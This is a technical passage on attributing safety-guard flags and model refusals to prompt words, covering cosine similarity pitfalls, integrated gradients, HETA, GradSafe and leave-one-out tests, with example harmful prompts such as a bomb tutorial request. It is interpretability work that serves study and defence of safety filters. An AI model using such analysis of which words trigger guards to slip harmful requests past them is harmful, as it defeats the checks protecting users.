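The first term is what the token's own vector adds to the score, and the sum is how much the token changes the other tokens' contributions. In the administrator's question about killing a Python process, "Python" might add only 0.05 through its own vector. If its presence also lowers the contribution of "kill" from 0.70 to 0.20, because it affects which sense of "kill" the model represents, the removal effect of "Python" is $0.05-0.50=-0.45$. "Python" then lowers the score more than any other word, but a ranking by closeness to murder would put it near the bottom, along with words that had no effect.

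Opitz, Möller and colleagues make a related point in *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025), a survey of methods for explaining similarity scores. Some retrieval systems match each token vector in one text with the closest vector in the other, which makes an attractive diagram of which words correspond. But the vectors come from the model's last layer and already contain information from the surrounding text, so a match between two vectors doesn't establish a match between the two input words.

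### Prompts that differ by a phrase

InGuard re-encodes the prompt after each deletion, which at least lets the other words' vectors change. The method still depends on the encoder's output reflecting the words that make a prompt safe or unsafe.

In *Safe-Embed*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2024) tested how well 11 sentence encoders, models that turn a whole text into one vector, represent safety. They paired each safe prompt from XSTest with an unsafe prompt that closely resembles it, writing 50 of the unsafe prompts themselves to complete the set. A good encoder should place the two prompts in each pair far apart.

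The encoders gave low similarity to pairs of prompts that used a word in two different senses or used it figuratively, as with the administrator's "kill". This is good evidence for similarity methods that use the whole prompt, because an encoder can often distinguish ending a program from ending a life.

Pairs that differed in context were harder. Most of the encoders gave very similar vectors to "What's the best way of stealing a car?" and to the same question with "in GTA 4" at the end, which makes it about a video game. Removing that phrase turns a harmless question into a request for help with a crime, but it hardly moves the embedding. A method that scores words by how far their removal moves the embedding would therefore give "in GTA 4" almost no importance, even though the phrase decides the outcome for any guard that handles both prompts correctly.

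The most similar pairs concerned history. Most encoders could barely distinguish the factual question of why Hitler attacked Poland from the loaded question of why he was right to do so.

Negation seems to cause the same problem. Opitz and colleagues describe a test by Weller and colleagues in which retrieval models had to rank documents that differed only by a negation. Most of the models did about as well as random ranking, or worse. Another study they cover found that similarity scores between sentences depended more on shared nouns than on shared verbs. If an encoder used in safety work behaves the same way, it could underrate the verb in a request, which is often what makes the request harmful. These results concern only similarity models. A guard trained to classify prompts may handle "not" well, in which case the word has a large effect that its embedding doesn't reveal.

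### What a cosine depends on

Cosine similarity treats every coordinate of a vector alike, so a few coordinates with very large values can swamp the rest. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured how far this goes in four language models of the time: GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. They wrote the cosine as a sum over coordinates,

$$\cos(u,v)=\sum_{d}\frac{u_d v_d}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

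and averaged each term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. The vectors have 768 coordinates. In the last layer of GPT-2, three of them supplied 97% of the average cosine. In two late layers of XLNet, a single coordinate supplied more than 99%.

In XLNet and GPT-2, which tokens counted as similar depended largely on a few dominant coordinates. Timkey and van Schijndel removed these coordinates and checked how well the new cosines predicted the original ones. In the last layer of XLNet, the new cosines explained only 3% of the variance in the originals after one coordinate was removed. In GPT-2, they explained 23% after three were removed. Removing a large but nearly constant coordinate would have changed little, since such a coordinate raises every cosine by about the same amount and does not affect the ranking.

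They then set individual coordinates to zero inside each model and measured how much its predictions changed. In GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the coordinates that dominate the cosine barely affected the predictions, while the mismatch in BERT was milder. As in the two-word example, the cosine in these real models depends mostly on directions that have little effect on the output.

Some of these coordinates respond to a token's position. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, two tokens that each came first in their text had an average cosine similarity above 0.99, whatever the words were, compared with 0.62 for tokens elsewhere. If similarity attribution compares the administrator's question with the unsafe term "murder" embedded on its own, the closest word in these layers would probably be "How", because both words come first in their texts.

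A simple correction is to standardise the vectors by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. After this, the cosines agreed better with people's judgements of word similarity in nearly all layers. The input embeddings of three of the four models hardly needed the correction, because no small group of coordinates dominated them. These models are small and old, and the figures may differ for current ones, but anyone with a sample of a model's vectors can repeat the measurement. Standardising makes the cosine a better measure of meaning, but it adds no information about what the guard does with that meaning.

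Cosine similarity also depends on how common a word is. In a regression on pairs of uses with the same meaning, *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022) found that the cosine fell by about 0.01 with each doubling of the word's frequency. This effect is small, but the difference between a rare word and one a thousand times more common is about 0.1.

### Same predictions, different cosines

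A deeper objection to cosine similarity is that some models can make the same predictions with different cosines. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studies linear recommender models, which predict whether a user will like an item from the dot product of their embeddings. Doubling one coordinate of every user's embedding and halving the same coordinate of every item's leaves the dot products and predictions unchanged, but changes the cosines between items.

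The same rescaling works on a guard that sums its token embeddings. Let the concept be $c=(1,1)$, with tokens $A=(1,0.2)$ and $B=(0.2,1)$, which are equally close to it. Doubling the first coordinate of all three vectors gives $A$ a cosine of 0.93 with the concept and $B$ one of 0.75. Doubling the second coordinate instead swaps these values. In both cases, halving the matching entry of $w$ keeps every guard score, and therefore every removal effect, unchanged. Similarity attribution would identify $A$ as the cause in one version and $B$ in the other, although both versions flag the same prompts.

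Whether a trained model has this freedom depends on regularisation, the penalty that keeps its numbers small during training. One common penalty applies to the product of the user and item matrices. Stretching the coordinates doesn't change this penalty, so the stretched versions are equally good solutions. Steck and colleagues show an extreme case in which one of these solutions gives every pair of different items a cosine of exactly zero. Another common penalty applies to each matrix separately. It makes the cosines unique, but they still may not be the best measure of meaning. The proofs cover only linear models, but Steck and colleagues expect similar or worse problems in deep networks, because different layers may have different penalties.

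Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, applied the idea to the hidden layers of two small image-recognition networks. He multiplied the vectors in a hidden layer by an invertible matrix and the next layer's weights by its inverse, so the predictions stayed the same. The average cosine between two images changed by 0.13 in one network and by 0.05 in the other. The overlap between each image's ten nearest neighbours before and after was 0.72 in both networks, where 1 would mean identical sets. Cain didn't test language models, which contain normalising steps that rule out many such transformations.

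*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) replies that the fault lies in the training. If developers rescale every embedding to length 1 during training, as they do for CLIP and many sentence encoders, the model can't stretch coordinates freely, and cosines measure what they appear to measure. Bouhsine accepts the criticism for models trained on plain dot products, and adds that rescaling their embeddings after training doesn't fix the problem.

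This is a fair defence of Stable Diffusion's image checker, which compares CLIP embeddings of whole images and whole phrases. It is weaker for scores on single words, because CLIP's training never directly compares the vectors at individual word positions, which are the ones an image generator receives. The defence also concerns whether cosines measure similarity, and even a well-defined similarity need not measure how much a word contributed to the flag. If the vectors for "kill" and "person" in the two-word example both have length 1, their removal effects are 0.21 and 0.99, and "person" is still the only word whose removal lifts the flag.

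### Borrowing an encoder

When the guard is closed, an analyst has to use embeddings from another model, and the scores depend on which model they choose. Among the 11 encoders in *Safe-Embed*, the average cosine between two random prompts ranged from 0.09 to 0.72. A cut-off of 0.7 would count more than half of all random pairs as similar with the highest-scoring encoder, but hardly any with the lowest. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (2026) compared two encoders on the same sentence pairs and found that a cosine of 0.8 corresponded to a human similarity rating of 0.763 with one and 0.189 with the other.

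Kim and colleagues correct for this by measuring each cosine from the encoder's own average for random pairs:

$$\cos_{\text{norm}}=\frac{\cos-\cos_{\text{mean}}}{1-\cos_{\text{mean}}}.$$

A value of 0 now means no closer than chance, and 1 still means identical direction. A raw cosine of 0.8 becomes 0.78 with the encoder whose average is 0.09, and 0.28 with the one whose average is 0.72. This puts the encoders on a comparable scale, but it never changes the order of pairs within one encoder, so it can't correct a wrong order.

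### Splitting a cosine among words

Some text filters decide by closeness, as Stable Diffusion's image checker does. Kim and colleagues describe a kind that keeps a database of known unsafe prompts. The filter embeds each new prompt, searches the database for similar ones, and blocks the new prompt if the similarity exceeds a threshold. The target score is then

$$F(x)=\max_k\,\cos\bigl(e(x),e(p_k)\bigr)-t,$$

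where $e(x)$ is the embedding of the whole prompt, $p_k$ a stored unsafe prompt and $t$ the threshold. The closest stored prompt explains the block, just as the concept with the largest margin does for the image checker.

Even when an encoder just adds token vectors, a token's own cosine with a stored prompt doesn't measure its contribution to the whole prompt's cosine. Suppose the stored prompt's embedding is $(1,0)$ and the new prompt has two tokens, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The new prompt's embedding is $(1,1)$, which has a cosine of 0.71 with the stored one. Without the token $(0,1)$, the cosine would be 1. Although that token's own cosine with the stored prompt is 0, its removal effect (the cosine with the token minus the cosine without it) is −0.29. The token lowers the cosine because the cosine depends on the direction of the summed vector, which any token can change.

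Removing one word at a time from the new prompt and re-encoding it, with the stored prompt held fixed, would give correct removal effects for this filter, but it would not show what each word matched. The administrator's question might be close to a stored prompt that asks for malware written in Python, mostly because of "Python" and "process", with "kill" contributing very little. Someone maintaining the database would want to know that, since it would suggest that the stored prompt catches too many ordinary programming questions.

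The answer has to be about pairs of words, because a similarity score multiplies two embeddings. A product doesn't divide between its factors. If $a=2$ and $b=2$, then $ab=4$. Setting $a$ to zero loses all 4, and so does setting $b$ to zero, so the two removal effects add up to 8. For an encoder that averages token vectors, the pairs are easy to write down:

$$e(x)\cdot e(y)=\frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}x_i\cdot y_j,$$

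where $x_i$ and $y_j$ are the token vectors of the two texts, and $n$ and $m$ are the numbers of tokens. Dividing every term by the lengths of $e(x)$ and $e(y)$ turns this into the cosine. The result is a table with a row for each word of one text and a column for each word of the other. Methods that produce such tables are called second-order, because they score interactions between two inputs where first-order methods score inputs one at a time.

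Real encoders are not averages, so the table has to come from somewhere else. Opitz and colleagues describe two methods. Integrated Jacobians moves gradually from a neutral reference input $r$ to the actual text $x$, and at each step it computes the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each coordinate of the embedding changes with each number in the input. Let $J_x$ be the average of these matrices along the way. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, it accounts for the whole change in the embedding:

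$$e(x)-e(r)=J_x\,(x-r).$$

Doing the same for the other text and multiplying the two results gives

$$\bigl(e(x)-e(r)\bigr)\cdot\bigl(e(y)-e(r)\bigr)=(x-r)^\top J_x^\top J_y\,(y-r).$$

The right-hand side is a sum over pairs of input features, one from each text, and adding up the features that belong to each token gives the table of word pairs. The left-hand side equals the dot product of the two embeddings only if $e(r)$ is zero. This isn't true of an ordinary encoder, so the exact version of the method needs one adjusted by further training. The exact version's table adds up to the similarity score, apart from a small numerical error, which was 0.001 after 50 steps in one example with a score of 0.618. An approximate version works on unmodified encoders.

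BiLRP, the other method, builds on layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a score back through a network one layer at a time and divides it among each layer's inputs. BiLRP does this separately for every coordinate of each embedding, then multiplies the two sets of results, which again gives a table of pairs. Researchers first developed it for images and later applied it to text.

Both methods take a lot of computation because they need a backward pass through the encoder for each coordinate of each embedding. Explaining one comparison between vectors of 768 numbers takes 1,536 passes. The entries in a table can also be wrong even when their total is correct, since many different tables have the same sum, and Opitz and colleagues advise against treating any of these explanations as the true one. If a separate classifier flagged the output, even a perfect table explains only the similarity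 score, not the classifier's decision.

### Where closeness is still useful

The assumption behind similarity attribution also appears in methods that don't use a list of unsafe terms. *Interpretation Meets Safety* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025), a survey of interpretation methods for language-model safety, describes techniques that compare the model's final output vector with the embedding of each input token and assume that more similar tokens mattered more. These vectors come from the model under study, which is an advantage over using a borrowed encoder, but the link between similarity and importance is still an assumption.

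Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs, is designed to keep similarity separate from causation. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail et al., 2026) describes how the model attributes an output to input tokens, concepts and training documents. For input tokens, it measures how removing them changes the output's logit. For training documents, it retrieves those whose internal representations most resemble the output's, which the paper labels "Similarity not causation". The paper explains that establishing a document's influence would require estimating what the model would have become without it. The same argument applies to a prompt's words, although rerunning a prompt takes far less compute than repeating training.

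Work on training data also suggests that close neighbours can make an item matter less. In *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) analysed the effect of removing one example from one step of training. Identical examples can have different effects if they come at different times. An early example has less influence on the final model if many later ones cover the same subject, such as quantum computing, because the later ones can teach it the same things. Similarly, a violent word in a prompt can have less influence on the output when it is surrounded by its synonyms, because they can have the same effect.

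Scoring a word by similarity takes a few multiplications, while measuring the effect of removing it takes a full run of the guard, or several runs of an image generator. Similarity is also a reasonable first guess, since a guard trained to detect violence probably does respond to many violent words. For a prompt of 500 words, an analyst could use similarity to pick 20 and run removal tests only on those. Researchers also use cosine similarity to narrow down features inside a model before they intervene on them.

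A shortlist like this can miss the word that mattered, as it would in the two-word example if it had room for only one. Two precautions help. The first is to add some randomly chosen words. If several of them have larger effects than the words picked by similarity, the concept list is a poor guide to this guard. The second is to replace all 20 shortlisted words at once before testing them separately. If the guard still flags the prompt, the remaining 480 words are enough to trigger it, and there is no point in asking which of the 20 was responsible.

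## Scoring words by gradients

Testing 500 words by removing them one at a time takes 500 extra runs of the guard. Gradients can be used to score every word with one forward and one backward pass, and the scores come from the guard that raised the flag rather than from a separate encoder. The analyst needs access to the guard's weights, which most hosted systems don't provide.

A gradient lists how fast a number changes as each of its inputs changes. If $F$ is the target score and $e_i$ is the embedding of token $i$, the gradient for that token is the vector $g_i=\partial F/\partial e_i$. Adding a small vector $\delta$ to the embedding changes the score by about $g_i\cdot\delta$. This approximation holds only for small changes, such as moving the embedding of "kill" by a thousandth of its length, which no edit to the prompt can produce. Deleting "kill" or replacing it with "stop" moves the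 embedding much further, and the score may not keep changing at the same rate over that distance.

### From a gradient to a score

The simplest way to turn the vector $g_i$ into a single number is to take its length, the gradient norm:

$$s_i=\lVert g_i\rVert.$$

*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the norm of the target's gradient with respect to a word's embedding measures the most that a tiny, fixed-size change to that embedding could change the target. In one of the paper's examples, the logit for "liberal" in a small Llama model is most sensitive to the word "Columbia". The norm has no sign, so it doesn't show whether "Columbia" raises or lowers the logit.

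Multiplying the gradient by the embedding gives a signed score, input times gradient:

$$s_i=e_i\cdot g_i.$$

The dot product of a word's embedding and the score's gradient with respect to that embedding estimates how much the score would fall if the embedding shrank to zero, assuming the gradient stays constant as it shrinks.

Integrated gradients drop that assumption. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from a baseline, move every embedding along a straight line to its actual value, and average the gradients along the way:

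$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(e_i-b_i)\cdot\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial e_i}\bigl(b+\alpha(x-b)\bigr)\,d\alpha,$$

where $x$ is the list of the prompt's embeddings, $b$ the list of baseline embeddings, and $\alpha$ the fraction of the distance covered. The changes in $F$ along the path add up to the total change, so

$$\sum_i\mathrm{IG}_i=F(x)-F(b).$$

The invented guard that multiplies a prompt's violence total by its people total shows how the scores differ. In "kill a person", the (violence, people) embeddings are $(0.9,0.1)$ for "kill", $(0,0)$ for "a" and $(0.2,0.8)$ for "person", so the guard's score is $1.1\times0.9=0.99$. The baseline is the zero vector for every token.

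| Token | Gradient norm | Input times gradient | Integrated gradients | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kill | 1.42 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.83 |
| a | 1.42 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| person | 1.42 | 1.06 | 0.53 | 0.90 |

The gradient norm is the same for all three tokens because the guard uses only the totals, so a small addition to the embedding of "a" would affect the score as much as the same addition to the embedding of "kill". Input times gradient ranks the words sensibly, but its values add up to 1.98, twice the guard's score they are meant to explain. The integrated gradients add up to exactly that score, 0.99.

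Even so, 0.46 is the share of the total effect that "kill" gets when all the words are replaced at once. Removing "kill" alone has an effect of 0.83. The two numbers would agree if the baseline changed only "kill" and kept "a person", because the sum rule would then assign the whole difference to "kill". But repeating this for every word takes more computation than running the guard once with each word removed.

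*GRAINS* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) applies integrated gradients to the log-probability of a preferred response minus that of a dispreferred one. It adds up the coordinates of each token's score and keeps the sign, so a negative score marks a token that favours the dispreferred response. For a refusal, the same calculation would separate words that favour refusing from words that favour complying, which the gradient norm can't do.

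### When the score has levelled off

Sundararajan and colleagues show what goes wrong with a plain gradient using a function equivalent to $F=\min(1,x)$. Take $x=2$ and a baseline of 0. The function is flat above 1, so the gradient at $x=2$ is 0, and input times gradient is also 0. Yet $F$ is 1 at the input and 0 at the baseline. On the path from 0 to 2 the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so

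$$\mathrm{IG}=(2-0)\times\tfrac12=1.$$

A guard whose output probability is close to 0 or 1 has a similar problem. If it turns a logit $z$ into a probability $p$ with the sigmoid function, the gradient of $p$ is $p(1-p)$ times the gradient of $z$, a factor of 0.25 at $p=0.5$ and about 0.001 at $p=0.999$. Every word's gradient shrinks by the same factor, so the ranking of words doesn't change, and an analyst can avoid the shrinkage by using the gradient of $z$ instead. Levelling off inside the network is harder to deal with because it can shrink the gradients of some words and not others.

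Removal tests can miss two equally violent synonyms because either one is enough to keep the score up, and gradients can miss them too. If a guard's score is the total violence of the words in a prompt, capped at 1, and each synonym contributes 1, then removing either word leaves the score at 1, and both gradients are 0. Integrated gradients from a zero baseline give each word 0.5, which is more useful here because the two words together account for the whole score.

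### Choosing a baseline

In the saturation example, the integrated gradient would be 0.5 with a baseline of 0.5, and 0 with a baseline of 1. Both values are correct relative to their baselines.

When a prompt has several words, the choice of baseline can also change how they rank. In "kill a person", the zero baseline puts "person" ahead of "kill", by 0.53 to 0.46. Suppose the analyst instead uses a padding token, which fills unused positions in an input, and its embedding is $(0,0.3)$. "Kill" now gets 0.70, "person" 0.46 and "a" −0.17. The scores still add up to 0.99 (apart from rounding), because the guard's score for three padding tokens is also 0. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the baseline's score is near zero, but both baselines pass that check even though they rank the words differently.

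For text, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest the zero vector as the baseline. Madsen and colleagues object that a model writing one token after another never learns to treat zero vectors or padding as an absence of information. Their Steerling-8B is a diffusion model that learns to fill in masked tokens at any position, so its mask embedding represents "no information at this position". They use that embedding as the baseline. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also masks the prompt. Its token scores, computed at successive steps of generation, add up to the effect of inserting the whole prompt. That total is a causal effect, but how it is divided among the words still depends on the path.

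The baseline also determines whether formatting can receive any credit. A chat model's input includes template tokens that mark where the user's message begins and ends. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026), a study of models that take both pictures and text, keeps these tokens in the baseline but replaces the user's text with padding and the picture with a black image. Its formula compares each token's embedding with the baseline's, so the template tokens score zero, and the entire difference between the prompt and the baseline is divided among the user's words and the picture. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) uses zero vectors as its baseline and then discards the scores of its instruction wrapper. The remaining scores needn't add up to the full difference, because some of it may belong to the discarded tokens.

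### The points in between

The point halfway between "kill" and the zero vector isn't the embedding of any word, and neither is the point halfway between "kill" and "stop". The guard can still compute a score and a gradient at these points because it only does arithmetic on vectors, but it wasn't trained on such inputs and nobody can type them. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) notes that points on the straight line may lie far from any real word.

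*Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021) replaces the straight path with one whose intermediate points are close to real words, so that the gradients come from more familiar inputs. But passing through a series of real words can turn the sentence into a different one, as *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) points out. Its method moves one word at a time while the others keep their actual embeddings, and the paper recommends the mask token as a baseline for models that have one.

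The scores depend on the path. In "kill a person", a path that adds "kill" first and then "person" gives them 0.09 and 0.90. The opposite order gives 0.83 and 0.16, and the straight line gives 0.46 and 0.53. Each pair adds up to 0.99. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal credit to words with the same role and the same values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of such methods, accepts this as a reason to prefer integrated gradients, but adds that every such proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. The proofs therefore can't show that a straight line between embeddings is a sensible way to represent a word's absence.

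In practice, the computer replaces the integral with a sum over a limited number of points. Nguyen and colleagues use 5 points for language models, and *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* uses 50. For $\min(1,x)$, five evenly spaced points ending at $x=2$ give a score of 0.8 instead of 1. An analyst can detect this error by checking whether the scores add up to $F(x)-F(b)$. The check does not detect a poor baseline, because exact scores add up to $F(x)-F(b)$ for every baseline.

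### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, the method behind BiLRP, also works backwards from the output, but it divides credit by rules instead of using gradients. If a unit has a relevance of 0.8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to its value, they receive 0.6 and 0.2. Repeating this at every layer gives each token a share of the target score.

A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, needs additional rules. Its attention layers build each position's output as a weighted sum $\sum_i\lambda_i v_i$, where the value vector $v_i$ carries information from position $i$ and the weight $\lambda_i$ scales it. Both the vectors and the weights depend on the words. A common rule treats the weights as constants and sends all the relevance back through the value vectors, so a word that acts mainly by changing the weights gets too little credit.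 "Python" might act this way in the administrator's question, by shifting attention away from the violent sense of "kill".

Sundararajan and colleagues object more broadly that two networks can give the same output for every input and still receive different relevance scores, because the scoring rules depend on how each network arranges its calculation. Gradients with respect to the input are the same for both networks. Steck and colleagues found a similar fault in cosine similarity, which can differ between models that make the same predictions.

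### Adding curvature and attention

Two methods from 2026 adapt gradients to models that generate text. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, explain the log-probability of a single output token by combining three quantities for each input token:

$$s_i=M_i\,(\beta S_i+\gamma K_i).$$

$S_i$ measures curvature, which is how fast the gradient changes as the token's embedding changes. To compute $K_i$, HETA masks the token and uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the probabilities of all possible next tokens shift. $M_i$ is a gate that follows attention through the layers, weights it by the size of the value vectors, and gives each token its share of what reaches the position where the model makes its prediction. The weights $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 0.5 in the main experiments.

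Pramanik and colleagues motivate the curvature term with a function that equals $x_1+x_2-2$ when this is positive and 0 otherwise. At $(0,0)$ the gradient is zero, although raising $x_1$ to 2.1 would raise the output to 0.1. But the function is flat around $(0,0)$, so its curvature there is zero too. The gradient and curvature of $\min(1,x)$ are also both zero at $x=2$. In both examples, only the masking term could register an effect. On a path from $(-1,-1)$ to $(0,0)$, integrated gradients correctly total zero because the output is 0 at both ends, but Pramanik and colleagues present this result as a failure of the method.

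Curvature can help where a score bends near the input, which a plain gradient misses, but it still may not identify the important words. In the guard that multiplies two totals, the curvature is the same for every token, so $S_i$ can't distinguish "kill" from "a".

The gate can reverse the removal test's ranking. In a made-up example that ignores curvature, masking "kill" gives a divergence of 0.6 and masking a line break gives 0.1. If their gates are 0.05 and 0.40, multiplying each divergence by its gate gives 0.03 for "kill" and 0.04 for the line break, so the line break ranks higher.

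HETA scores are never negative, so a high score for "Python" could mean that the word encouraged the refusal or discouraged it. Because $K_i$ covers every possible next token, a word can also score highly by changing which of two polite refusals the model begins with. An analyst who cares about the contrast between refusing and complying would have to compute it separately.

Pramanik and colleagues tested HETA on four models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters. To reduce computation, they approximated the second derivatives, processed text in overlapping windows of 512 tokens and, for the largest model, computed curvature in only the last six layers. They still list running time, memory and long texts as limitations.

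Grad-ELLM is cheaper because it masks nothing and needs no second derivatives. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, start from the weighted sum that an attention layer computes at the last position. If $o$ is that sum and $\ell$ the logit of the next token, the score of token $i$ in one layer is

$$H_i=\max\Bigl(0,\ \lambda_i\sum_c\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial o_c}\,v_{ic}\Bigr),$$

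where $c$ runs over the coordinates. With the model's true attention weights $\lambda_i$, the expression after the comma would be input times gradient, applied inside the network: what token $i$ adds to the layer's output, multiplied by how much the logit responds. Grad-ELLM then combines the scores from several layers, and repeats the process for each word that the model generates.

Huang and Chan make two changes that cause the scores to reflect the model's calculation less closely. They replace the true attention weights, which tend to concentrate on a few tokens, with similarity scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They also set negative contributions to zero, so a word that made a refusal less likely looks the same as a word with no effect. Separately, beyond the first layer, the vector at the position of "kill" already contains information about the words before it, so its score doesn't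 measure the effect of "kill" alone.

Grad-ELLM spreads credit more broadly. For a negative film review, it highlighted the phrase "very little positive", while other methods tended to pick out "positive" or words near it. This makes the explanation more plausible, but not necessarily more faithful. Huang and Chan argue that the faithfulness measures on which HETA reports its large lead can favour methods with higher average scores.

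### "Okay" against "Sorry"

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, applied integrated gradients to reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. They studied three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, one based on Llama and two on Qwen, alongside ordinary instruction-tuned models from the same families. Their target score for a reasoning model was

$$F(x)=z_{\text{Okay}}(x)-z_{\text{Sorry}}(x),$$

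and for an instruction-tuned model it was the reverse, "Sorry" minus "Okay".

One test prompt asked for a detailed tutorial on making a bomb. In the reasoning model, the attribution fell mostly on "Write", "detailed", "tutorial" and a line break, and "bomb" received much less than in the instruction-tuned model. To measure this across a set of harmful requests, Yang and colleagues sorted tokens into harmful ones and structural ones, which are instructions and formatting. Peak structural dominance is the highest score of any structural token divided by the highest score of any harmful token. First harmful rank is the position of the first harmful token when all tokens are ranked from highest score to lowest.

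| Model | Reasoning model's final response | Peak structural dominance | First harmful rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | Refusal | 1.87 | 5.32 |
| Instruction-tuned | Harmful answer | 2.19 | 5.63 |
| Reasoning | Refusal | 3.28 | 4.38 |
| Reasoning | Harmful answer | 3.50 | 3.72 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the instruction to produce a response drives the opening "Okay", "effectively blinding the model to the harmful subject matter". The first measure fits this conclusion, since structural tokens dominate more in the reasoning model. The second measure fits less well, because harmful words rank higher in the reasoning model than in the other model, and highest when the reasoning model went on to give a harmful answer. Yang and colleagues argue that the model detects the harmful words but the structural ones outweigh them. However, structural tokens dominate to nearly the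 same degree whether or not the reasoning model eventually refused, so their dominance does little to explain which requests got through.

The reversed target makes the comparison between models harder to interpret. A harmful word that pushes towards "Sorry" has a negative score in the reasoning model and a positive one in the instruction-tuned model. If the measures use signed scores, such a word would rank low in one model and high in the other even if both responded to it identically. Absolute values would avoid this, but the definitions don't specify whether the study used them. The description of the method also omits the baseline. A baseline that kept the formatting fixed would have given the line break a score of zero.

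The target is also an indirect measure of refusal. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the first word was a reliable sign of refusal, but most of the reasoning models' replies began with a word like "Okay" or "Alright" even when the model later refused. So these scores help explain why a reply opened with "Okay", but not why the model refused or complied.

When Yang and colleagues forced the reply to begin with "Safety", the rate of unsafe responses fell from 49.2% to 20.1% in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 37.4% to 4.5% in the 8-billion-parameter one. This is causal evidence that the opening of a reply strongly affects its safety, but it doesn't show which words in the prompt produced the usual opening. They report no test that removes or replaces prompt words.

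To find the parts of the network involved in refusal, Yang and colleagues had a language model turn harmful prompts into harmless ones with as few changes as possible, such as changing a request about making a bomb into one about making bread. Measuring the "Okay" margin on both versions would show how much the harmful word contributes. If swapping that word barely changed the margin, while replacing "Write" or "tutorial" changed it a lot, the claim about structural tokens would have much firmer support.

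### Gradients that compare prompts

Some safety filters use gradients without scoring any words. In *GradSafe*, Xie, Fang and colleagues (2024) pair each prompt with the reply "Sure" and compute how the model's parameters, the numbers set during training, would have to change to make that reply more likely. They observe that unsafe prompts require similar changes to certain parameters, while safe prompts require different changes.

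GradSafe finds these parameters with only two safe and two unsafe reference prompts. It divides the parameter gradients of a Llama 2 model into about 2.5 million slices and keeps those that best separate the two kinds of prompt. For a new prompt $x$ the score is the average cosine over the slices it kept:

$$F(x)=\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k\in K}\cos\bigl(\nabla_{\theta_k}L(x),\,u_k\bigr),$$

where $L(x)$ is minus the log-probability of "Sure", $\theta_k$ the parameters in slice $k$, $K$ the set of slices kept, and $u_k$ the average gradient of the unsafe references. A score above 0.25 counts as unsafe. On XSTest, GradSafe reached an average precision of 0.936, compared with 0.889 for Llama Guard, which had needed about 10,000 training examples.

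In *Gradient Co-occurrence Analysis for Detecting Unsafe Prompts in Large Language Models*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2025) raised this to 0.955 with a variant called GradCoo. It compares each prompt with the safe references as well as the unsafe ones, and it ignores the signs of the gradients, so two prompts that would push a parameter in opposite directions can count as similar. Restoring the signs nevertheless cut the result to 0.575.

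Neither score measures the effect of individual words. A parameter is used at every position in the prompt, and its gradient adds up the contributions from all of them, so the result is one list of numbers for the whole prompt. An analyst could test whether "kill" led GradSafe to flag the administrator's question by replacing it with "stop" and measuring the change in GradSafe's score. That would explain GradSafe's flag, but not a refusal by the Llama 2 model whose gradients it uses.

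## Removing and replacing words

Leave-one-out applies the removal test to every token in a prompt. The analyst scores the full prompt, then deletes each token in turn, scores what is left and restores the token. For $n$ tokens this takes $n+1$ runs. The method needs only the target score, not the model's weights.

If the flag is a refusal, the analyst doesn't have to generate a new reply each time. One pass over the altered prompt, followed by the original refusal, gives the probability of that refusal. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DeShortcut-Align*, use this to find words that trigger refusals in reasoning models. They replace each token of a harmful request with a neutral mask token and compute

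$$s_i=\left|\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t\in A}\Bigl(\log p(y_t\mid x_{i\to\text{mask}},c,y_{<t})-\log p(y_t\mid x,c,y_{<t})\Bigr)\right|,$$

where $A$ is the set of token positions in the refusal and $c$ is the chain of reasoning that the model wrote before it. They average the result over three ways of formatting the prompt.

The absolute value hides whether a word encouraged or discouraged the refusal. Because $c$ is fixed, the score also leaves out any effect the word had through the reasoning, and may be far too low. For example, if the reasoning includes "the user wants to kill a process", that sentence stays in the input when "kill" is masked in the prompt. Measuring the total effect would require the model to reason again about every masked prompt, which is slower and adds random variation.

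For long prompts, Leap Laboratories' *Why did ChatGPT say that?* describes hierarchical perturbation, a search that can take fewer runs. It removes large overlapping chunks first, then splits only those whose removal changes the output by more than a threshold. If the output depends on a tenth of the tokens, this takes a fraction of $n$ runs, though poor settings can raise the number to $4n$ or more. The search can also miss words. If two equally violent synonyms are in different chunks, removing either chunk alone changes nothing, so the search discards both.

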